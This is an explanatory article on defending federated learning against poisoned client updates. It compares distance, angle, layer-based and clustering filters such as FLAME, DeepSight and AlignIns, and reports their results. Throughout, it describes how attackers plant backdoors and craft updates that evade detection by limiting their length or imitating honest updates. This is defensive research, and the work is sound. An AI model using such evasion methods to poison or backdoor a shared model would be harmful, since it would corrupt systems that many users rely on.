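# Clustering and spectral detection of malicious updates in federated learning

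## What does the server see, and why might a malicious update stand out?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model and sends that out for another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting that data. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at WeBank among the deployments of federated learning.

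The server cannot supervise its clients, so an attacker who controls some of them can send updates that damage the model or insert a backdoor. Some defences compare the updates that arrive in a single round and discard those that differ from the rest. They may group the updates into clusters, or first compress each update to a few numbers, which may make unusual updates easier to spot.

### One round of federated averaging

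At the start of round $t$ the server sends the current global model to $K$ clients. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written $w_t$. Client $k$ runs ordinary training on its own data for a few passes and ends with slightly different parameters $w^k_{t+1}$. The client's update is the difference, $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$. The server then computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

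where $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total over all clients in the round. (McMahan and colleagues average the local models instead of the updates, which comes to the same thing because the weights sum to one.) Work on attacks often drops the weights and counts every client equally. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, the paper behind a defence of that name which joins a clustering filter to other safeguards, do so because a malicious client could lie about the size of its dataset to gain influence.

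In a toy model with two parameters and five clients of equal weight, four honest clients send the updates (1.0, 0.2), (0.9, 0.3), (1.1, 0.1) and (1.0, 0.2). If the fifth client were honest too, the average would be near (1.0, 0.2). If it sends (−9.0, 0.2) instead, the first coordinates sum to 4.0 − 9.0 = −5.0 and the average becomes (−1.0, 0.2), which reverses the model's movement along its first parameter. Nothing in the formula limits what a client may send, so a single compromised client can push a plain average anywhere, as Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*.

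### What the server has to go on

A company that trains a model on its own machines can search the training set for mislabelled or planted examples, but a federated server has no access to the training data. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) argue in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* that federated learning is vulnerable to poisoning because no central authority can validate the data. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023) add in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* that the server cannot see the local training process either. The server therefore cannot confirm that a client trained on real data, or that it trained at all, and collecting the data to check would defeat the purpose of federated learning.

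The server sees one vector per client, with one number for each model parameter. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, each vector had about 431,000 numbers for a classifier of handwritten digits and about 20 million for a word predictor. The vectors are not labelled as honest or malicious. The server also has the global model it sent out, and it may have kept updates from earlier rounds. Some defences give it a small clean dataset of its own for reference. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers and, for their own tests, preferred defences that don't need such a dataset, because a server might not have one in practice.

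### What an attacker may be after

In untargeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the global model useless by raising its error rate on all kinds of inputs. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, an attacker might do this to a competitor's service.

In label flipping, a malicious client keeps its real inputs but changes their labels, then trains as usual. Tolpegin and colleagues relabelled all examples of one class as another, for instance airplanes as birds, so that the global model would make the same mistake. Fang and colleagues changed the labels across all classes, which harms the model more generally. Relabelling a single class can do a lot of damage while barely lowering overall accuracy. When 40% of clients labelled dogs as cats in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, the share of dogs that the model recognised fell to 0%, while its overall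 accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

A backdoor is even harder to notice, because the model gives the attacker's chosen output on certain trigger inputs and behaves normally on everything else. Nguyen and colleagues mention a street-sign classifier that reads a 30 km/h limit as 80, and they test a network monitor that classifies infected devices' traffic as normal. Ordinary test data contain few or no triggers, so ordinary testing will not reveal the backdoor.

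How much control the attacker has over the update affects detection. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) separates data poisoning, where the client trains on corrupted data, from model poisoning, where the client manipulates the update directly. A data-poisoning attacker influences the update only indirectly, through training, while a model-poisoning attacker can choose its values.

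### Three shapes of poisoned update

A vector has a direction and a length, and Nguyen and colleagues use these two properties to sort backdoored updates into three shapes. The usual measure for direction is the cosine distance,

$$1 - \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_j \rVert}$$

which is 0 for two updates that point the same way, 1 for two at right angles and 2 for two that point in opposite directions. It ignores length entirely.

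In the toy example the honest updates lie around (1.0, 0.2). A malicious update of (−0.2, 1.0) has the same length as that vector but stands at right angles to it, a cosine distance of 1. Updates of this first shape tend to come from clients that train hard on the attacker's task, with a large share of poisoned data or many passes over it. The second shape points in the usual direction but has an unusual length. An update of (10, 2) has a cosine distance of exactly 0 from (1.0, 0.2) and ten times its length, so a filter that looks only at angles would let it through. (The update of (−9.0, 0.2) that wrecked the average is odd in both respects.)

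The third shape is close to honest updates in direction and length. In the extreme case, a malicious client could send (0.9, 0.3), exactly what the second honest client sent, and no rule based only on this round's numbers could tell the two apart. Copying an honest update would not plant a backdoor. It is an open question how much harm an update can do while staying within the natural spread of the honest ones, and the answer depends on how wide that spread is. Nguyen and colleagues accept that no filter can guarantee to find every such update, and they rely on FLAME's other components to handle the ones it misses.

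### The bet, and the data that strain it

All these filters rely on the assumption that honest updates resemble one another more than they resemble malicious ones. Tolpegin and colleagues base their defence on a version of this assumption, that malicious clients' updates have characteristics honest updates lack.

There is good reason to expect this when the training examples are shuffled and dealt out to the clients at random. Such data are called IID, for "independent and identically distributed". McMahan and colleagues note that the expected loss on any one client's data, $F_k(w)$, then equals the loss on all the data, $f(w)$. The expected gradient, which gives the direction in which training moves the model, is therefore also the same for every honest client. Honest updates differ mostly because each client happened to receive different examples, while a client that trains toward some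 other goal has a reason to send an update that points in a different direction.

Real clients rarely hold such data. One person photographs dogs and another photographs food, so each dataset reflects its owner rather than the population. McMahan and colleagues warn that with non-IID data, $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$. The suspicious update (−0.2, 1.0) could therefore come from an honest client whose pictures all belong to one rare class.

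Researchers can use datasets whose examples already belong to different owners, such as FEMNIST, which holds characters handwritten by 3,400 people. More often they produce label skew by dividing an ordinary dataset unevenly by class, usually in one of two ways.

One way to simulate non-IID data is to give each client a fixed share of one class. Fang and colleagues split the clients into as many groups as there are classes and send each example to the group that matches its class with probability $p$, by default 0.5. With ten equally common classes, about half of a client's data comes from a single class, and if the rest spreads evenly, each of the other nine supplies a little under 6%. Nguyen and colleagues use a variant that draws a fixed fraction of each client's images from a designated class and the rest at random. With ten classes, IID data correspond to $p = 0.1$ in the version of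 Fang and colleagues, but to a fraction of 0 in the variant.

The other way draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of proportions that sum to one. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) applied it to 100 clients with 500 CIFAR-10 images each. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the skew. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, all clients approach the same mix, and as it approaches 0, each client ends up with a single class. Values of $\alpha$ are not always comparable between papers. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by each class's overall share, so with ten equal classes every class gets $\alpha/10$. Other papers write $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$, which normally means that every class gets the full $\alpha$. Their 0.5 would then be equivalent to 5 in the notation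 of Hsu and colleagues, a much milder skew than 0.5 in that notation.

About half of the 50 papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed tested their defences on IID data, where malicious updates are most likely to stand out. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, lists ten of the defences as designed for IID data only. Nearly all of the 17 also need an honest majority. Clustering filters rely on this assumption because grouping updates by similarity does not reveal which group is honest, so they usually treat the largest group as honest.

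### Filtering clients and averaging robustly

A filter accepts or rejects each client's update before the server computes the average. In the toy round, rejecting the fifth client's update leaves four, with an average of (1.0, 0.2).

The coordinate-wise median gets the same result without rejecting anyone. For each parameter $j$ separately, the server sorts the values that the clients sent and takes the middle one:

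$$\Delta[j] = \mathrm{median}(\Delta_1[j], \ldots, \Delta_K[j])$$

The first coordinates, in order, are −9.0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so their median is 1.0. The median of the second coordinates is 0.2. The trimmed mean is a similar rule that drops a set number of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end gives about (0.97, 0.2). Both rules can discard a client's value for one parameter and use its value for the next, so they don't produce a list of suspect clients.

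Robust averages also have weaknesses. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, Fang and colleagues raised the error rate of a digit classifier trained using the median from 6% to 28%, even though the attacker saw only the data and models of the clients it controlled. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, who reimplemented the median to compare it with their own method, it kept backdoors out on three datasets, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.1%, against 92.2% with no attack and no defence. A perfect filter would avoid that loss of accuracy because it would leave a plain average of honest updates, but one that makes mistakes can discard everything an honest client learned in that round.

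### How to score a filter

Two measures describe the final model. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs it gets right, and backdoor success rate is the share of trigger inputs for which it gives the output the attacker wants. Three other measures describe the filter's decisions. The table gives their values for a hypothetical round in which the filter rejects 45 of 100 clients, including all 10 malicious ones.

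| Measure | Calculation | Invented round |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious clients caught | malicious clients rejected ÷ all malicious clients | 10 ÷ 10 = 100% |
| Share of rejected clients who were malicious | malicious clients rejected ÷ all clients rejected | 10 ÷ 45 = 22% |
| False rejections, as a share of honest clients | honest clients rejected ÷ all honest clients | 35 ÷ 90 = 39% |

The filter scores perfectly on the first line but poorly on the second, where rejecting clients at random would score 10% on average. A filter can just as easily fail in the opposite way. If it rejects only one client, and that client happens to be malicious, it scores 100% on the second line and 10% on the first.

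The invented round mimics a real result. Against a backdoor attack on a word predictor trained on Reddit posts, Nguyen and colleagues report a "TPR" of 22.2% and a "TNR" of 100% for FLAME's filter. Their TPR is the share of rejected clients that were malicious, and their TNR is the share of accepted clients that were honest. The filter therefore caught every malicious client, but more than three quarters of the clients it rejected were honest. TPR normally stands for true positive rate, the share of malicious clients caught, so a reader who assumed that definition would wrongly conclude that the filter missed most of them. Detection rates from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominators.

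FLAME as a whole did well in that experiment on both measures of the final model. The backdoor success rate was 0%, and main-task accuracy was 22.3%, against 22.7% with no attack. (Next-word prediction is hard, so low accuracy is normal.) Rejecting that many honest clients seems to have reduced average accuracy only slightly. The average would not show whether accuracy fell sharply for some users, and Khan and colleagues found that only 4% of the papers they surveyed measured performance client by client.

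## Should whole updates be compared by length, by distance or by angle?

A filter scores how unusual each update is, and the choice of score largely determines which of the three shapes of poisoned update it can catch. The simplest scores measure the whole update's length, its distance from other updates or its angle to them.

### What each measure registers

The length, or norm, of an update with $p$ parameters is

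$$\lVert \Delta \rVert = \sqrt{\Delta[1]^2 + \dots + \Delta[p]^2}$$

The Euclidean distance between two updates is the norm of their difference, $\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert$. The table lists the norm of each of the three malicious updates from the toy round, along with its Euclidean and cosine distances from the honest update (1.0, 0.2), which has a norm of 1.02.

| Malicious update | Norm | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
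|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 1.0), unusual direction | 1.02 | 1.44 | 1 |
| (10, 2), unusual length | 10.2 | 9.18 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.3), close to honest | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.008 |

The norm misses the first update, cosine distance misses the second, and nothing catches the third. Euclidean distance catches the first two because it mixes length and angle. If $c$ is the cosine distance between vectors $a$ and $b$, then

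$$\lVert a-b \rVert^2 = (\lVert a \rVert - \lVert b \rVert)^2 + 2\,\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert\, c$$

Distance depends on both length and angle, so a harmless difference in length can outweigh a harmful difference in angle. Suppose an honest client trains for more steps than the others and sends (3.0, 0.6). This update points in the same direction as (1.0, 0.2) but lies 2.04 away from it, which is farther than the malicious update (−0.2, 1.0), so a filter that ranks updates by distance from (1.0, 0.2) would reject the honest client first.

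If the server rescales all updates to the same length, the first term is zero and the two distances always produce the same ranking. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025) applies this result to updates that the server has clipped, meaning shortened to a maximum length. However, clipping does not lengthen short updates, so the result holds only if every update reaches the maximum.

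### Updates or whole models

A server that knows the global model can compare either the clients' updates or their complete local models. The choice greatly affects cosine distance but has no effect on Euclidean distance, where the global model cancels when one local model is subtracted from another.

Suppose a global model $w$ has norm 100, two updates each have norm 1, and all three vectors are at right angles to one another. The cosine distance between the updates is 1. The local models $w + \Delta_1$ and $w + \Delta_2$ each have norm $\sqrt{10{,}001}$, and their inner product is 10,000, so the cosine distance between them is $1 - 10{,}000/10{,}001$, or about 0.0001. If the first update were ten times longer, the cosine distance between the updates would still be 1, but the cosine distance between the models would rise about fiftyfold, to 0.005.

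As long as the updates are much shorter than the global model, the distance between local models is roughly

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_1^{\perp} - \Delta_2^{\perp} \rVert^2}{2\,\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

where $\Delta^{\perp}$ is the part of an update at right angles to $w$. So the cosine distance between whole models behaves like a squared Euclidean distance between updates. It is sensitive to length, and it barely registers changes along $w$ itself.

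Papers often blur the distinction between comparing updates and comparing local models. Nguyen and colleagues write that FLAME measures angles between updates, which an attacker cannot change by scaling an update up. But their formula and algorithm both use the cosine distance between local models, which scaling does change. A filter built from the formula would catch overlong updates better than the text implies, but would be worse at isolating differences in direction.

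*Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues, 2025) goes further and reduces each client to one number, the cosine similarity between its local model and the global model. It then clusters these numbers, arguing that clustering works poorly on vectors with very many coordinates. In the example above, an update of norm 1 would score 0.99995 and one of norm 10 would score 0.995, so the score mostly reflects length. Two updates of equal length that point in opposite directions, both at right angles to $w$, would get the same score.

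Whole-model comparison is also common in work that groups honest clients by the kind of data they hold. *FedAPTA* (2025) compared four measures on local models and found that cosine similarity was best at identifying two devices with similar data. *Opinion Dynamics-based Coalition Formation for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous IoT Systems* (2026) tries both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity on local weights, since the two can give different results when norms differ. These findings don't show which measure is best for filtering, because a measure that separates honest clients by their data is useful for grouping them but causes a filter to reject some of them.

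### Why distances lose contrast in high dimensions

Small random differences add up over the many coordinates of a real update. Suppose that every honest update equals a common vector $\mu$ plus normally distributed noise, independent in each of $p$ coordinates, with variance $s^2$. Subtracting one honest update from another cancels $\mu$ and leaves a difference with variance $2s^2$ in each coordinate. The square of that difference has mean $2s^2$ and variance $8s^4$. The squared distance between two honest updates is the sum of these squares over all coordinates, so it is about $2ps^2$, with a standard deviation of $s^2\sqrt{8p}$.

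A malicious update has the same noise plus a fixed shift $d$, which raises its expected squared distance from an honest update to $2ps^2 + \lVert d \rVert^2$. The shift can be detected from a single pair of updates only if $\lVert d \rVert^2$ is well above $s^2\sqrt{8p}$.

With a million parameters, the squared distance between honest clients is about 2,000,000$s^2$, give or take 2,800$s^2$, so the shift must be well above 53$s$ to show. A typical honest update lies 1,000$s$ from $\mu$, so distance can in principle expose a shift much smaller than an honest client's ordinary deviation. But even a shift of 106$s$, twice the 53$s$ threshold, raises the squared distance by only about 0.6%. Comparing the suspect with many honest clients lowers the threshold only to about 38$s$, because the suspect's own noise does not average out.

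The model overestimates how well the filter works because it assumes independent noise. Honest clients with different classes of data differ in many coordinates at once, which spreads their distances more widely and raises the threshold.

Distance also doesn't show which coordinates shifted. If an attacker moves 16 coordinates by 10$s$ each, the total shift is 40$s$, below the threshold for a single pair, even though each of those coordinates is ten standard deviations from its mean. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to measures of overall length and direction, since both can miss changes to a small number of parameters. A server that knew the direction of $d$ could measure along it, where the noise is only $s$. PCA is one way to look for such a direction.

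*Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different remedy, the Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences without squaring them. It cites a theorem that the gap between the largest and smallest distance grows like $\sqrt{p}$ for Manhattan distance but stays roughly constant for Euclidean distance. This argument seems weak, because Manhattan distances themselves grow like $p$ and Euclidean distances like $\sqrt{p}$, so the gap relative to the distances shrinks at the same rate for both. In the toy model, Manhattan distance is slightly worse than Euclidean distance at detecting a small shift spread evenly over the coordinates.

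Nguyen and colleagues found on three datasets that honest updates get shorter over successive rounds of training. Xu, Zhang and Hu conclude in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) that length becomes less useful as the model converges, while direction stays informative. Shrinking alone would not make length less useful, because a server compares updates within a round, and one that is ten times longer than the rest stands out just as much when they are all short.

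*Secure-CHG* (2026) argues that comparing updates by direction fails too, because near convergence the average update is little more than noise. The toy model supports this. The cosine similarity between two honest updates is about $\lVert\mu\rVert^2/(\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + ps^2)$. With a million parameters, that is 0.5 when $\mu$ has norm 1,000$s$ but only 0.01 when it has norm 100$s$. In the second case honest updates are almost at right angles to one another, so a right angle is no longer suspicious. *Secure-CHG* also assumes that the malicious update imitates noise perfectly, so its conclusion describes a worst case.

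### Combining several measures

If each measure misses a different shape, using several together is an obvious thing to try. Huang and colleagues describe each client by three numbers: the Manhattan norm of its update, the Euclidean norm of its update, and the cosine similarity between its local model and the last global model. For each number, the server adds up the absolute differences between this client and all the others. This gives every client $i$ a vector $x'_i$ of three totals, which the server combines into one score:

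$$\delta_i = \sqrt{x_i'^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} x_i'}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the totals in that round. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to measures on which clients vary widely, and avoids double-counting measures that overlap. The server keeps a fixed share of clients with the lowest scores and averages their updates.

In the main CIFAR-10 tests, ten of 200 clients took part in each round, and one malicious client appeared every tenth round. The data were skewed across clients, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The table shows the backdoor success rate, in percent, for three attacks. One scales up the malicious update. Another keeps the update's length within a limit. The third does the same but plants the backdoor on unusual images that honest clients are unlikely to hold.

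| Measures in the filter | Scaled up | Limited length | Limited length, unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 64.80 | 14.44 | 55.10 |
| Manhattan | 0.56 | 25.56 | 64.80 |
| Euclidean | 0.56 | 17.78 | 54.08 |
| Cosine | 2.22 | 30.00 | 66.84 |
| Manhattan and cosine | 1.67 | 23.68 | 6.63 |
| All three | 0.56 | 0.56 | 3.06 |

Each measure alone stops the scaled-up update, but none stops the attacks that limit the length of their updates. Several do worse than no defence, probably because a filter that rejects honest clients and keeps the malicious one gives the malicious client a larger share of the average. Manhattan distance alone is never better than Euclidean distance alone, which counts against the theoretical argument for it. All three measures together work far better than any one, and main-task accuracy on the hardest attack is 86.86%, compared with 87.14% with no defence.

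The weighting matters as much as the choice of measures. When Huang and colleagues replaced the covariance step with division by each measure's largest value, the backdoor success rate on the hardest attack rose from 3.06% to 62.24%. A single extreme client can set the largest value and shrink everyone else's differences towards zero. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (2026) combines cosine with Euclidean distance but still divides the Euclidean distances by the largest one in the round.

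It is less clear why the combination works. For a given Euclidean norm, the Manhattan norm is small when an update changes a few parameters a lot and large when it changes many parameters slightly, so the two norms together indicate how concentrated the change is. That could expose an attack that keeps its Euclidean norm normal. Direction matters less than the name "cosine" suggests, because the method never measures the angle between two clients' updates. Two exactly opposite updates, both at right angles to the global model, have the same Euclidean norm, Manhattan norm and cosine with the global model.

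Keeping a fixed share of the updates is another weakness. Huang and colleagues got their best results by keeping 30%, although anything from 10% to 70% gave a low backdoor success rate. At 30%, the server discards 70% of the updates in every round. Nine rounds out of ten have no malicious client, so all the updates discarded in those rounds are honest.

### How the results held up

Two later groups tested the method against attacks they chose themselves and found little or no protection. Xu and colleagues used 20 clients, four of them malicious. On IID CIFAR-10, the backdoor success rate averaged 61.1% over six settings, compared with 61.7% for plain averaging. On CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes, it was 99.3%, compared with 97.5%. On skewed CIFAR-10 data, the method did worse than plain averaging, with an average success rate of 73.5% over six settings, compared with 60.2%.

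Zhang, Yu and colleagues also used 20 clients but made 30% to 50% of them malicious. The average backdoor success rate was 66.7% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, compared with 81.5% under plain averaging. It was 84.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 97%, and 76.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.6%.

More frequent attacks may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. In one of Huang and colleagues' original tests, four of the ten clients in every round were malicious, each planting part of a shared trigger, and the method held the backdoor success rate to 9.98%. When Xu and colleagues retested the method against the same type of attack, with a smaller proportion of malicious clients and IID data, the rate was just over 50%. The networks and triggers differed, and perhaps the implementations did too. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks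 and defences, documents how much such details vary between papers. It also reports outright errors in published code, including one in an attack's code that severely weakened its copy of a defence. The retests show that the method's success depends heavily on the setting, but they don't prove that the original numbers were wrong.

Xu and colleagues propose AlignIns, a defence that relies more on direction. It computes the cosine similarity between each update and the global model. It also finds the majority sign (plus or minus) for every parameter across all clients, then checks how often each client matches that sign on the 30% of parameters it changed most. The server rejects any client whose score on either check is more than one standard deviation from the median, then clips the remaining updates to their median length. AlignIns has performed better in tests by other researchers. Zhang,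 Yu and colleagues measured average backdoor success rates of 4.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.4% on CIFAR-10.

When Xu and colleagues removed parts of AlignIns, a single measure was enough only on IID data. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, the cosine check alone left a backdoor success rate of 3.8% on IID data but 77.6% on skewed data. Adding the sign check lowered the rate on skewed data to 47.0%, and clipping the remaining updates lowered it to 1.7%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-100 when they scored each update by its average cosine similarity to the others. The backdoor success rate for all four attacks was between 2% and 3% with a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0, but between 21% and 33% at 0.5, where the data are more skewed.

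The filtering that makes AlignIns robust probably also rejects honest updates. If honest scores followed a normal distribution, about a third of them would fall outside one standard deviation on each check, even in a round with no attack. Without an attack, AlignIns had a main-task accuracy of 59.2% on skewed CIFAR-100 data, compared with 63.3% for plain averaging.

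## Do single layers, frequencies or model responses separate attackers better?

In a model with a million parameters, noise from honest training can hide a small malicious shift when the server measures the whole update. The server can instead examine the part of the update where an attack is most likely to show, such as a single layer, or run the client's model and examine its outputs. Both approaches discard most of the update, and they help only if they remove more noise than signal.

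### What the server gains and risks by discarding coordinates

In the toy model, with independent noise of standard deviation $s$ in each of $p$ coordinates, a malicious shift $d$ shows only if it is well above $(8p)^{1/4}s$, or about 53$s$ for a million parameters. Suppose the server keeps only $q$ coordinates, and these contain a share $\varphi$ of $\lVert d \rVert^2$. The shift must then be well above

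$$\frac{(8q)^{1/4}}{\sqrt{\varphi}}\, s$$

If the server keeps a thousand coordinates and they contain the whole shift, the threshold falls to about 9.5$s$. Discarding 99.9% of the noise gives only a modest gain because the threshold depends on the fourth root of $q$. The loss can be much larger if the kept coordinates miss some or all of the shift. If the shift is spread evenly over all million coordinates, the thousand contain only 0.1% of $\lVert d \rVert^2$ and the threshold rises to about 300$s$. If the thousand contain none of the shift, the server cannot detect it, however large it is.

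The two effects cancel when $\varphi = \sqrt{q/p}$. A layer with a thousandth of the parameters is therefore worth isolating if it holds more than about 3% of the squared shift. This condition is lenient, which helps explain why small layers near the output are popular.

Some attacks concentrate their changes in a few dimensions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that such an attacker can otherwise resemble an honest client. But the server doesn't know in advance which dimensions will change. An attacker who knows which ones the server checks also has a reason to leave those unchanged, so a good representation is one that an attack cannot avoid changing.

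### The output layer carries labels, honest or not

The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class. Neuron $c$ has a bias $b_c$ and a vector of weights $v_c$, which it applies to the activations $h(x)$, the outputs of the layer before it. A function called softmax then turns the neurons' scores into probabilities $p_c(x)$. With the usual loss function, one step of training at learning rate $\eta$ changes the neuron by

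$$\Delta b_c = \eta \cdot \mathrm{mean}\big(y_c - p_c(x)\big), \qquad \Delta v_c = \eta \cdot \mathrm{mean}\big((y_c - p_c(x))\,h(x)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for examples labelled $c$ and 0 for all others. The bias therefore moves by the share of the client's examples labelled $c$, minus the average probability the model gave to $c$.

An untrained model may give each of ten classes a probability of 10%. If a malicious client with equal numbers of all ten classes relabels its dogs as cats, 20% of its labels are "cat" and none are "dog". Training this model then raises the cat bias by 0.1$\eta$ and lowers the dog bias by the same amount. An honest client whose pictures are 20% cats, no dogs and 10% each of the other eight classes produces the same changes, so a filter that uses only these biases cannot distinguish the two clients.

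The weights do differ, because the malicious client trains its cat neuron partly on the activations of dogs. Tolpegin and colleagues use the weights of individual output neurons in their PCA defence. The biases also become more informative as training goes on. Suppose the model now gives the right class a probability of 90% and splits the rest equally among the other classes. The honest client's cat bias rises by only 0.011$\eta$, because the model already classifies its cats correctly. The malicious client's still rises by 0.1$\eta$, because the model classifies almost every relabelled dog as a dog.

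Late layers do carry signs of an attack, as is commonly claimed, but they also reflect label skew among honest clients. How well a filter separates the two depends on which part of the late layers it uses, and when.

### Measuring how varied a client's labels are

A backdoor usually has a single target output, so a client that trains hard on it uses one label far more than the rest. Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSight*, built a defence on this. For each output neuron $i$, the server adds up the absolute changes in its bias and weights, then squares and normalises the total:

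$$E_i = |\Delta b_i| + \sum_h |\Delta v_{i,h}|, \qquad C_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}$$

Scaling the whole update leaves $C_i$ unchanged. The server then counts the classes for which $C_i$ exceeds a fraction of the client's largest value. This fraction is 1% or one divided by the number of classes, whichever is larger. A client is suspicious if its count is at most half the median count.

In an invented round with ten classes, a client with varied data has values of $E_i$ between 4 and 6. All ten pass the threshold, so its count is 10. A malicious client has $E_i = 20$ for its target class and 4 for every other class. Since $(4/20)^2 = 0.04$ is below the required tenth, its count is 1. If the median count is 10, the server treats any count up to 5 as suspicious, so it labels the malicious client correctly. But an honest client with pictures of a single rare class could produce the same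 numbers. Adding up absolute values also discards the direction of the weight changes, which distinguished relabelled dogs from real cats.

The method can also fail by accepting attackers. Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2023) object in *FreqFed* that DeepSight assumes honest data have many more labels than backdoor data, which is false if every honest client has only one label. The median count could then be 1, and the server would mark a client as suspicious only if its count were 0. No client can have a count of 0, because its largest value always passes its own threshold, so the server would accept everyone.

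DeepSight reduces the risk to unusual honest clients by judging them in groups. It describes each client in three ways:

- the values $C_i$ for all classes;
- the cosine distances between its output-bias changes and those of other clients;
- its model's response to 20,000 random inputs, measured for each class as the average ratio of the local model's probability to the global model's.

Random inputs are enough for the last of these because training heavily on one label tends to raise that label's probability on any input. The server clusters the clients separately by each description, using HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm that determines the number of clusters from the data. It then sets the distance between two clients to 0 if they share a cluster and 1 if they don't, averages these distances over the descriptions, and clusters the clients again using the averages. It rejects a whole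 cluster if at least a third of its members are suspicious. The server can therefore keep a small cluster of unusual clients if most of them have varied labels.

On a word predictor trained on Reddit posts, with ten malicious clients out of 100, DeepSight's filter rejected all ten malicious clients and no honest ones. FLGuard, an earlier version of FLAME, also caught all ten but rejected about 39 honest clients, much as FLAME did in its own Reddit test. This is strong evidence that DeepSight's representation can spare honest clients whose data differ. But text suits the method unusually well because, although people write about different things, each person uses many different words, while the backdoor needs only a few target words. Having only ten classes, as in some image classifiers, makes it much harder to distinguish a client with varied data from a suspicious one.

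The filter also depends on the backdoor being simple. Rieger and colleagues tested it on network traffic from nine types of household device. The attacker wanted a monitor to classify a botnet's traffic as normal. When the attacker hid one stage of the botnet's activity, the filter alone reduced the backdoor success rate from 100% to 0%. When the attacker hid thirteen stages at once, the filter reduced the rate only from 43.9% to 42.9%. Clipping the updates reduced it to 11.5%, and clipping and filtering together reduced it to 1.1%.

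The filter also missed malicious models when clients poisoned only a small share of their training data. When they poisoned 8% or 10% of it, the filter missed 6 of 25 malicious models, and at 5% it missed all of them. Clipping still kept the backdoor from working in that experiment.

Rieger and colleagues also tested whether an attack could avoid the output layer. Malicious clients that left this layer unchanged failed to learn the backdoor on the traffic data, even with much longer training. This supports the choice of layer for a small network, but a larger network might have enough capacity to learn a backdoor in its earlier layers.

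### One layer further back

The penultimate layer, just before the output, describes an input in more detail than a list of class scores. A defence called FLARE compares its activations. Jeong, Son and colleagues (2022), in *FedCC*, describe how it works. The server feeds the same data to every local model, records the penultimate activations, and measures how far apart the resulting sets are using the maximum mean discrepancy:

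$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(A,B) = \mathrm{mean}\,k(a,a') + \mathrm{mean}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathrm{mean}\,k(a,b)$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are activations from one client's model, $b$ and $b'$ are activations from another's, and $k$ is a similarity score that is high for nearby vectors. The result is close to zero when both sets follow the same distribution. FLARE gives less weight in the average to clients whose activations are far from those of other clients. In FLARE's tests across several datasets and network designs, honest models were closer to one another than to malicious ones.

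However, FLARE needs an auxiliary dataset to feed to the models. Phan, Nghi and colleagues (2026) criticise this requirement in *PenTiDef*, since it could leak private information and limit where the method works. If the dataset lacked a class that only a few clients hold, the comparison would also show little about what those clients had learned.

FedCC, the defence of Jeong and colleagues, does without data by comparing the penultimate layer's weights. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that researchers developed to compare neural networks. The server works out how similar the layer's weight vectors are to one another in the global model, does the same for the local model, and compares the two tables of similarities. The score is

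$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y)}}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the two sets of weights and HSIC measures how closely their tables agree. The score runs from 0 to 1. The server then clusters the clients by their scores and weights their updates accordingly, layer by layer.

CKA ignores rotations, so turning all the weight vectors together leaves the score at 1. This helps when comparing networks that started from different random parameters, because matching neurons may be in different positions. But clients in a federated round all start from the same global model, so their neurons already match, and ignoring rotations only discards information. Like other scores that compare each client only with the global model, CKA can also miss a difference in direction between two clients.

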